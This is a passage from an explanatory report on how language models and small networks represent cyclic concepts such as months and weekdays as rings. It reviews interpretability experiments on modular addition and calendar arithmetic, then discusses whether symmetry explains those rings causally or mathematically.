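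The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as in the earlier account of GPT-J, and needs to multiply coordinates. Ordinary attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention weights were constant, so that it could only add the two vectors before passing them on. They found that it used what they call the Pizza algorithm. It starts from the average of the two points on the circle,

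$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr),$$

where *w* is the angle per step. On a clock face, *w* is 30 degrees. For 6 + 7, the average lies at 195 degrees, 0.97 from the centre. For 10 + 3, it lies at 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. The two averages lie on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc in which the average falls.

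The method fails for opposite hours, since 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums but both average to the centre. Using several circles with different step sizes reduces the problem. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three.

They then varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, from constant to ordinary, and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Other networks placed the numbers on lines or Lissajous-like curves instead of circles, although the addition table and its symmetry were the same.

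Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the contrast between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. They examined the inputs to all the neurons that respond to the same circle in two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation. The points filled a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle predicted by the Clock algorithm. They conclude that the Clock does not arise in practice.

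That conclusion concerns the layer just after attention, and the networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between *a* and *b*, on a scale where 1 means no dependence. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. The reply makes it doubtful that these results come from two separate algorithms, since the ordinary network also contains the disc.

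Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find another geometry in a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb).$$

The architecture determines which of the data's symmetries a representation can keep, and the torus keeps more of them than the disc does. Moving *a* forward by three and *b* back by three leaves the sum unchanged, and on the torus this is a rotation. On the disc, the same change takes 7 + 6 to 10 + 3 and moves the point from near the rim to near the centre, so no rotation can produce it. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side has separate first-layer weights for each, so it can rotate one number's circle without rotating the other's, which a network that adds the embeddings first cannot do.

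### Memorising a graph

Networks may also learn the same data with or without a geometry that reflects its structure. Suppose a model has to memorise only that each month neighbours the next. It could give every month a direction at right angles to all the others and store the twelve pairs in a weight matrix that acts as a lookup table. Or it could place the months on a ring, where neighbours have large inner products. Both solutions have the calendar's full symmetry, but the lookup solution puts January as far from February as from July, while the ring puts January and July far apart, although no training example mentions the two together.

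Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that networks tend towards the second kind of solution (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*). They trained transformers and Mamba models to memorise the links of a graph. The resulting embeddings reflected distances across the whole graph, including those between points that never occurred together.

The main test used a graph in which many paths of equal length lead out from one root. The model learned all the links and the complete paths to some of the endpoints, then had to produce the paths to the others. If it stored the links in a lookup table, it would need one lookup per link, with no training signal for the intermediate steps. The time needed to learn such a chain should grow exponentially with its length. The transformers succeeded even on very large graphs, which makes sense if the embeddings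 already contain the distances between nodes.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then considered why networks learn the geometry instead of a lookup table. The path-finding task cannot be the reason, because training on the links alone also produces the geometry. It appears even when the embeddings have enough dimensions for a lookup table. Simplicity doesn't explain it either, since for some graphs the geometry takes at least as many numbers to describe as the table.

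Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the effect in a much smaller model, similar to Node2Vec, which learns only one vector per point and scores pairs by inner products. Ordinary training to predict the neighbours favours the leading eigenvectors of the graph, as in the ring of months. Explanations that follow Levy and Goldberg attribute this preference to a limit on dimensions or to added penalties, but here it arose without either. The small model's geometry was clearer than the transformer's, so they suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage. How the two compete during training remains open, and the evidence for useful reasoning comes from artificial graphs.

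By contrast, Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder lost its ring once it had enough dimensions. It only had to reproduce its input, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models had to predict one item from another, a task for which distances are useful.

### Are representations converging?

Other evidence suggests that separately trained networks become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as image models and language models grow, the distances between their representations of the same items become more similar. The researchers proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

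If that is right, the choices described above should matter less as models improve. But that depends on how one measures similarity. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), subtracts the average from each network's representations of the same items and compares the two Gram matrices. It is 1 if the matrices are proportional. The CKA is 0.70 between the ring of twelve months, using the exponential kernel that falls by a factor of *e* over three months, and twelve equidistant points, which have no order. For the four seasons and the regular tetrahedron it is 0.90. Two representations can therefore score fairly high even when one has lost the cyclic order.

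Chance also raises such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger or deeper networks can score higher merely because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling the items, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. The networks still had similar sets of close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly concludes that the relations between items converge, rather than their exact distances.

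If networks agreed about which months are neighbours, they would share the calendar order but differ in the sizes of the ripples. We would expect this if the order comes from the data, while the architecture and optimizer affect the sizes. But these studies compared large mixed collections of items, so they do not test the months directly.

Similarity can also come from the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, training lowered the average CKA between models from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared language statistics. A CKA of 0.612 is therefore not by itself evidence of learning. Trained models may still share something learned from the data, because the similarity after training may have a different source from the similarity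 before it.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that there is little agreement on what the models would be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. This is close to the explanation of the months' ring. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also suggest that common structure in data may be the ultimate source of similar representations. They cite work by Karkada, a co-author, so this is not an independent endorsement. They also describe agreement in outputs, where image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

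### Simple statistics come first

Networks may also share geometry because they learn the same statistics early in training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) reports that image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, first use the averages and covariances of their inputs and only later use higher-order statistics.

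*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this in two ways. The first test used artificial data that match the training data's simple statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on these data early in training and then lost the ability. The second test changed the simple statistics of one class of images to match those of another. Early in training, networks classified the altered images as members of the second class. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that models that generate images also learn simple statistics before more complex ones.

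In language models, the corresponding simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes evidence that models fit these first and more complex structure later. The ring of months depends on how often pairs of words occur together, so we expect different networks to learn it early and diverge later, as they learn from longer contexts.

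The order runs from averages to pairwise statistics to statistics of larger groups. Within the pairwise statistics, it doesn't determine which wave comes first, and this is where gradient descent and an idealised Muon differ. Refinetti and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, so their result may not hold for other optimizers.

The tendency to learn simple statistics first may itself come from the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that most patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, are simple. If so, networks trained on text whose strongest regularities involve three words at a time should learn those regularities first, and a ring that depends on pairs of words would appear late.

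## Does a network use the shape that its data gave it?

GPT-2 represents days and months in rings but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a network may not use a ring that it learned from its training text. Experiments that change activations inside larger models show more about whether and how those models use their rings.

### Writing a different day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

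| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing (expected) | 7 | 12 |

They then intervened on the two larger models. They reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. To turn "two days from Monday" into "two days from Friday", they set the circle coordinates to Friday's position at 206 degrees and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. The activation now identified the day only by an angle, calculated from the formula rather than taken from a real Friday prompt. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should move towards Sunday.

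In the early layers this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a Friday prompt. It usually worked better than copying the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

The circle that the sparse autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the fitted one. It also worked better at other layers. At layer 6, intervening with the autoencoder's plane still changed the answer, while intervening with the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

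Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

The circle is therefore enough to specify the day. The experiment doesn't show that the models need the circle, because the intervention averaged away everything else that might have identified the day. It also doesn't show that they add by rotating around the circle, since a network that decoded "Friday" from the angle and then looked up the answer in a table would pass the same test. Engels and colleagues suspected that the models do add on a circle, using something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm, because they found a second circle, representing the answer, in the late layers at the last token.

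### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues looked for the addition step inside Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of these models. To work out "six months after August", a network could use ordinary addition to get 8 + 6 = 14, then convert 14 to 2 for February. If it instead added by moving around a ring of twelve positions, it would have no separate intermediate value for 14, because 2 and 14 are the same point on the ring.

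They first located the addition with distributed alignment search. This method looks for a few directions in the activation that represent one input to the problem, so that copying only those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer as if only that input had changed. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, eight of the 4,096 dimensions were enough to swap the month with 93% success, and eight were enough to swap the number of months with 98% success. Just after that MLP, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain addition found the same layer.

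The ring of months was present at the month's own token throughout the network. At the last token, a probe found no reliable ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

The most direct evidence came from copying activations between kinds of prompt. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations along the answer's directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Month prompts whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March.

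The network sometimes output 114 instead of 14. We would expect this from a code made of waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every one of those waves. Probes trained only on addition found waves with these periods in both addition and the calendar tasks, and none of the waves had a period of 12 or 7.

Feucht and colleagues then used the probes to set the waves to a chosen sum, and on average this moved the model's answer to the matching month. But they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal, and the steering largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". The waves at layer 18 are therefore probably not the only thing that determines the answer.

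### The neurons that add

In the MLP of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs lie largely in the directions that carry the answer to an addition. They set these neurons to zero in one run and all the other neurons in that MLP to zero in another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for sums of two numbers up to 100 and for calendar questions that add at most one full cycle.

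| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. For example, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector whose direction gives the sum's remainder modulo 5. Two neurons represent whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to the months next to the correct one, which have the wrong parity.

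Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find such a product in GPT-J. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends more on the starting hour and the other more on the number of hours to add. These neurons could compute the product needed to add angles.

The model's mistakes also fit ordinary addition. It was right on every month question whose sum was 12 or less and on 55% of the others. Part of that gap comes from the larger numbers in the second group, as in "twenty months after October". But among questions that add at most twelve months, the published figures still imply about 67% accuracy on those that run past December. If the model rotated a ring, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

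The ring of months has the calendar's cyclic symmetry, but the computation uses an order with a first and a last month. This order presumably also comes from the text, since people write August as 8 in dates.

When the model answers a month question wrongly, it has often still added correctly. Copying from these failed questions into an addition prompt produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The weak step is converting the sum to a month, such as 30 to June, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this.

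The weekday results are harder to interpret. They only made sense if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. These numberings partly agree, because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the periods used for weekdays can't distinguish 10 from 0. Still, Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day's representation at its own token, where Llama-3.1-8B also has a ring. But they undermine the inference that a model adds on a circle because its late layers arrange the answers in one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle of answers appears after the sum has been computed. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may work differently.

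### Are the stretches between the days in use?

If seven points on a circle represent the days of the week, the arcs between them could represent times between the days. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday after "very late on" and slightly closer to Sunday after "very early on". They concluded that the model's circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

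One steering experiment seemed to support the idea that a network uses the shape its data gave it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the last-token activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. They fitted a closed curve through the seven averages and replaced the activation with points along it. As they moved along the curve, the model's probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved in a straight line between the same endpoints, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

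Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. The total deviation was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line on weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 on months. In the reverse test, they searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. They conclude that the geometry of the representations constrains what the model does.

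Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between days on the ring are natural to the model and whether it uses them. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they steered the activation of the weekday's token around the ring at layer 2. Equal steps hardly changed the output near a day but changed it much more between two days.

They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that networks are less sensitive around activations that occur naturally, so the pattern suggests that the model responds to points between days as it does to activations that don't occur naturally.

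The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For movement along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Over all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity form, so low sensitivity may not reliably mark natural activations.

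### Clock times, doubts and web pages

If the angle of a day's activation encoded time continuously, it would shift over 24 hours by the full gap between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues put 22 clock times into sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Early times moved the day's activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

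They then checked whether the model uses these small shifts, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also made an equally large push in the direction that separates early from late times, after removing its component along the ring. This moved the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring.

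The stretches could also represent doubt between two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed lined up with one day or the other. At an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre. The two groups of activations overlap for neighbouring days, so the pattern is clear only for days two or three apart.

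Finally, they took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first the gaps between days did not look empty, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared.

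The stretches are empty only after this correction, which the model can't make in the same way because it processes only one version of each sentence. A later layer that read the day only from the angle in this plane would sometimes get the day wrong because of the surrounding text. To avoid this, it must also use other directions or take the context into account. The correction still shows that context rarely moves one day towards another relative to the other days.

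### Why steering was smooth in one study and stepped in the other

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, at the token where the model is about to answer. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, at the day's own token. They used different sentences instead of the arithmetic questions, because those questions push the model to name a day. The seven day names receive 74% of the next-word probability after an arithmetic question and 2% after Gupta and colleagues' sentences.

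The wording does not explain the difference, because the steps also appeared when Gupta and colleagues steered the day's token at layer 2 in the arithmetic questions. They attribute the smoothness to the late layer. Near the output, a change in the activation passes almost directly into the scores for the answers, so moving from the Monday average to the Tuesday average gradually replaces one answer with the other. Halfway along, the model gives some probability to each day, which it can do without an activation that represents Monday night.

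A change made in an early layer passes through many more layers, which can suppress small differences near a day and amplify differences between days. Steering the day's token stops working by layer 22, while steering the answer token has no effect before layer 18. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama combines its inputs around layer 18.

The results of Wurgaft and colleagues therefore support the view that the ring describes which answers the model treats as neighbours, but they are weaker evidence about what the model does with the ring earlier in its computation.

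Their other experiment raises a problem for explanations based on training data. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with a long random walk over it, so that neighbouring words followed one another. The activations formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout, and moving an activation along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row or column without much affecting the other. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this arrangement can't have come from training statistics, because the words had no such relation before the prompt. It could still have come from the prompt's statistics. The sheet is domed, which the researchers attribute to the walk visiting the inner points more often than the outer ones.

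### What co-occurrence predicts between the points

The derivation from word statistics gives a position to every word that has a row in the co-occurrence table, including the seven days of the week. We can evaluate the sine and cosine halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the table has no row for that point, so the theory predicts no representation there. It also doesn't describe what later layers would do with an activation placed there. The seven spokes are therefore compatible with the theory, which doesn't require a continuous curve through the seven points.

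The theory allows words to lie between the days on the ring, as "weekend" does in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues analysed only excerpts that ended in the name of a day, so they could not have found "weekend" there.

The small shifts for early and late times could also have a statistical source, if "late on Monday" co-occurs with "Tuesday" slightly more often than "early on Monday" does. But the similar shifts for "notably dusty" make that hard to establish.

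Karkada and colleagues' hidden-season model includes a continuous variable, the time of year. The model describes how the text might arise, but a network trained on that text need not represent every value of the variable. Months would test this better than weekdays, because season words and dates fall between month names. If a network uses the intermediate positions, its sensitivity should be low near "winter" as well as near December and January. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar extension to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, because day names may be unusually likely to produce separate states.

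## Is an explanation from symmetry causal or mathematical?

The explanation of the ring of months combines a theorem with facts about the world. The theorem that every circulant table has waves as eigenvectors would be true even if nobody had ever written a text. What people write about the months, and what training does with it, could have been different. We can also change the text and train again. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the theorem or the facts explain the result in such cases.

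### Explaining by what would change

Many philosophers have held that a scientific explanation describes the causes of what it explains. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties causes to experiments, a view called interventionism. Roughly, as Lange (2013) summarises it in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, C is a cause of E exactly when suitable interventions on C can systematically change E. Explaining a result then means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different.

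A see-saw shows how symmetry fits into this account. It stays level if and only if the turning forces on its two sides cancel, so we can infer either fact from the other. But the forces explain the position, because we can tip the see-saw by changing the forces and can't change the forces by acting on its position alone. The see-saw stays level whatever the size of the forces, as long as they match. French and Saatsi (2018), in *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, treat this symmetry between the forces as a high-level feature of the causes, on which the outcome depends.

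### Explaining by what could not happen

Lange argues that some scientific explanations are non-causal, and he calls them distinctively mathematical. In his example, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any, and she fails because 3 does not divide 23. The numbers count as causes by Woodward's standard, since she would have succeeded with 24 strawberries. Lange still considers the explanation non-causal, because it works by showing that success was impossible, even under different laws of nature. The number of strawberries, the number of children and the rule against cutting are part of the question, because they define the task.

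According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, nearly everyone accepts that mathematics is an excellent way to represent causes, for example in explaining why Halley's comet has a period of 75 years. The dispute is about cases like the strawberries.

A less obvious case is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the bob of another. Two angles describe its position, and each returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form a torus. The potential energy assigns a height to each point of the torus, and a theorem about such surfaces gives

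$$N_{\min} - N_{\text{saddle}} + N_{\max} = 0.$$

A double pendulum's potential energy has at least one minimum and one maximum, so it also has at least two saddle points. The pendulum can rest at any of these points, so it has at least four equilibrium positions, whatever its masses and even with springs attached. If we calculated the forces on two different pendulums separately, we would find at least four such positions for each, but the agreement would look like a coincidence.

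Lange also considers explanations from symmetry in physics non-causal. For example, energy conservation follows from the laws of nature being the same at all times, and he regards this symmetry as a constraint on what the laws could be. The symmetry of the months in text is much weaker, because it doesn't constrain what anyone can write. Brunner and colleagues removed the corresponding symmetry from their songs by transposing them all to C major or its relative minor.

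### Premises that could have been false

The philosophical works cited here discuss strawberries, beehives and stars but not trained networks. Applying their accounts to the months is therefore this report's analysis, not a position any of the philosophers has published.

Karkada and colleagues separate an assumption about the text, a result about training and a proposition about circulant tables. If we add the shape of the kernel, the argument has these premises:

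| Premise | Could it have been false? | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The co-occurrence of two months depends only on their separation | Yes | Text that treats some months differently |
| Co-occurrence falls steadily as the separation grows | Yes | Text in which opposite months often appear together |
| Training gives the words the table's leading eigenvectors as coordinates | Yes | Another objective, too few dimensions or stopping early |
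| The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves | No | Nothing |
| Among the rings, a steadily falling kernel makes the once-a-year one the widest | No | Nothing |

The premise about training is itself partly a fact about an algorithm that people designed and partly a theorem. The algorithm, a simplified word2vec, minimises the difference between the Gram matrix and the table. The theorem is that the leading eigenvectors are the best solution. No one has yet derived the premise for large language models.

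The ring of months in Gemma 2 2B is a contingent fact, because a conclusion can't be more necessary than the premises it depends on. It is necessary only that if a network's month vectors reproduce a table with these features, the months lie on a ring with ripples.

### The question decides how much the theorem explains

Peter Lipton's example of tossed sticks, which Lange discusses, shows how the same facts can support either kind of explanation. If we toss a bunch of sticks and freeze the scene as they tumble, more are nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there are more horizontal directions. If all directions are equally likely, 50% of the sticks are within 30 degrees of horizontal and 13% are within 30 degrees of vertical.

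The explanation is geometric if we take for granted that the throw was even and ask how it could produce such an uneven result. But if we ask only what caused the result, the answer must include the fact that the thrower and the air favoured no direction, which makes the explanation an ordinary causal one.

When we ask why the months form waves in a network that copies a text with calendar symmetry, we take the contingent facts about the network and the text for granted, and the theorem answers the question. But if we ask why the months lie on a ring in Gemma 2 2B, those facts are part of what we want explained, so the answer has to include what English text is like and how Google trained the model.

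The similar rings in different corpora support the mathematical reading. They appear for months in Wikipedia, weekdays in OpenWebText and major chords in Bach's chorales. If we derived each ring separately from its own corpus and training run, their similarity would look like an accident. The theorem shows what the rings have in common, but it assumes that all three corpora have the symmetry. The symmetry has causes, such as the repeating calendar and composers' habit of writing in many keys.

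Lange, by contrast, argues that the explanation of why bees build hexagonal cells is causal as a whole. It uses the fact that a hexagonal grid divides a flat surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter, and other philosophers had called it mathematical. Lange replies that it works by describing the selection pressure on bees to save wax. He thinks only a narrower fact has a mathematical explanation, that no division of a flat comb into equal areas would use less wax than hexagons.

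The closest parallel to the months comes from his later book, *Because Without Cause*. Gas that starts at one point in a uniform medium spreads out in a bell-shaped curve, and the astronomer John Herschel derived this curve from symmetry. In outline, suppose that the spread from left to right is independent of the spread from front to back, and that only the distance from the starting point matters. The concentration then satisfies

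$$f(x)\,f(y) = F(x^2 + y^2),$$

and the only smooth solutions that fall off with distance have the form $f(x) = A e^{-x^2/b}$. As Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, report, Lange classifies this explanation as causal, because the symmetries describe the initial state of the gas and the processes that move it. The months' symmetry likewise belongs to the text that gives rise to the ring, so by this standard the ring has a causal explanation.

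Jha and colleagues think that Lange's classification is inconsistent. For example, a theorem guarantees that at any moment some pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature. Lange counts this as a mathematical explanation, although it also depends on the contingent fact that temperature varies continuously. They argue that he gets such cases by moving causal facts out of the answer and into the question, and that if this is allowed, every application of mathematics becomes a distinctively mathematical explanation, while if it isn't, there are no such explanations.

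In *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) replies that his account is consistent, that it doesn't make such explanations too common to be interesting, and that he doesn't manipulate the questions.

The dispute matters less for the months than for the strawberries. Jha and colleagues would call the explanation of Gemma's ring causal because they call all such explanations causal. Lange's criteria probably make it causal too, because the symmetry of the text is not more necessary than a law of nature and isn't part of what makes something a month. December comes before January by definition, but the definition doesn't require writers to mention the two together as often as June and July.

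The symmetry of the text can explain why the months lie on a ring because the text is separate from the vectors, but a symmetry of the vectors themselves can't. Lange gives the example of someone who says that planets have elliptical orbits because the distances from two fixed points add up to a constant everywhere on the orbit. The distances do add up to a constant, and the theorem about ellipses is necessary, but this doesn't explain the orbits. It would be the same mistake to say that the months lie on a ring because the inner products of their vectors follow a cosine.

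Some questions about networks do resemble the strawberries. A two-dimensional embedding of the four seasons that keeps their constant wave has only one dimension left, and a circle needs two, so no optimizer can put the seasons on a circle. If a network adds hours using only the average of their two points on a clock face, it can't get both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 right, because both pairs average to the centre. No training of the later layers can change this. Mathematics explains why these outcomes are impossible, but which of the remaining possibilities occurs depends on contingent facts.

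### Running the argument backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that arguments like the strawberry one work equally well in reverse. One could argue that Mary doesn't have 23 strawberries because she divided them evenly among her three children, and 3 does not divide 23. This argument is valid and uses the same theorem, but it doesn't explain how many strawberries she has, because her even division is only evidence about the number in the pile. In the original example, the direction of explanation comes from a fact about the world, that the children's portions come from the pile.

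Craver and Povich also give a way to make causal explanations look mathematical. The length *l* of a flagpole's shadow depends on the pole's height *h*, the sun's angle $\theta$ above the horizon, and the fact that light travels in straight lines. If the question already includes all of this, the answer needs only trigonometry, $\tan\theta = h/l$. But the shadow still has a causal explanation. Similarly, we can phrase a question about the months so that the circulant theorem is the whole answer, but that doesn't show that the ring has a mathematical explanation.

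Lange has replied that the empirical fact is constitutive of the task or arrangement in question only in the legitimate cases, not in the reversed ones. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) finds this reply unsatisfactory because of how it treats the notion of being constitutive. Craver and Povich had already shown that the reply is easy to get around. We can explain why Terry can't untie a trefoil knot by proving that nobody can untie one without cutting the lace. In reverse, we can ask why Terry has no trefoil knot in *the shoelace he untied*. The untying is now part of the question, but the argument still doesn't explain anything.

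Suppose we have a network's vectors for the four seasons but not the text it learned from. For every season, the inner product (the kernel) is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with its opposite. If the network copied its text's statistics exactly, the text must have had the same kernel and therefore the same symmetry. The vectors then imply the symmetry of the text just as strictly as that symmetry implies the shape of the vectors.

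Researchers do reason from a model's representations back to its data. Storan and colleagues estimated a kernel for stars from Mistral's activations and found that it resembled the kernel in four old astronomy books. The activations are evidence about how people write about the sky, but they do not explain why authors mention neighbouring stars together.

The statistics of the training text explain the geometry of the vectors, rather than the reverse, because the text exists before the network and training carries its statistics into the weights. Changing the text and training again can change the vectors, but editing a trained network's vectors doesn't change its training text. A network's output can end up in the text that trains later networks, so editing its ring of month vectors could affect how often months co-occur in that later text. That effect is also causal, but it doesn't change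 the text behind the original ring.

### When nobody can intervene

Interventionism has trouble with symmetries that nobody can change. French and Saatsi discuss white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun. These stars stop collapsing at a certain size because no two electrons can be in the same state. This rule, Pauli's exclusion principle, follows from a symmetry of quantum states under the exchange of identical particles.

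No experiment can turn this principle off, but physics still implies that the collapse would not stop without it. French and Saatsi argue that this kind of what-if information explains the white dwarf, although the symmetry isn't a cause. The symmetry restricts which states are possible, and the idea of intervention doesn't seem to apply to it. Causal explanations also provide what-if information, so a single account can cover both causal and non-causal explanations. Alexander Reutlinger defends a similar theory, in which counterfactual dependence is common to all explanations.

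Craver and Povich find this approach plausible but incomplete, because what-if statements can also hold in reverse. In some contexts it is true that if the shadow had been longer, the flagpole would have been taller, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the flagpole's height. Only facts about the world can determine which what-if statements explain something.

*The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* sets out a further puzzle about explanations that rely on pure mathematics. If explanations show what a phenomenon depends on, and pure mathematical facts don't stand for anything physical, how can a physical phenomenon depend on them?

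The example of the months avoids both problems. The relevant what-if questions are about the text and the training, and we can answer them by experiment. We never have to ask what would happen if circulant tables had different eigenvectors. This makes the ring of months more like the see-saw than the white dwarf.

The symmetry of modular addition is more like the one behind the white dwarf. Every complete table of sums modulo 59 has it, and removing it would change the task. But this necessary symmetry doesn't make any one geometry necessary. Networks trained on these sums arrange numbers on circles, lines or other curves, and their inner layers form discs or tori, depending partly on the architecture.

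### Good codes and how networks reach them

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register, for example, computes the sum of the prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows. The implementation level covers the gears or circuits that carry out these steps.

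Much of the theory of the ring of months is at the computational level. It covers what the embeddings are for (reproducing the co-occurrence table) and which embeddings do this best. Whether Llama computes "six months after August" on a ring or by ordinary addition is a question at the algorithmic level.

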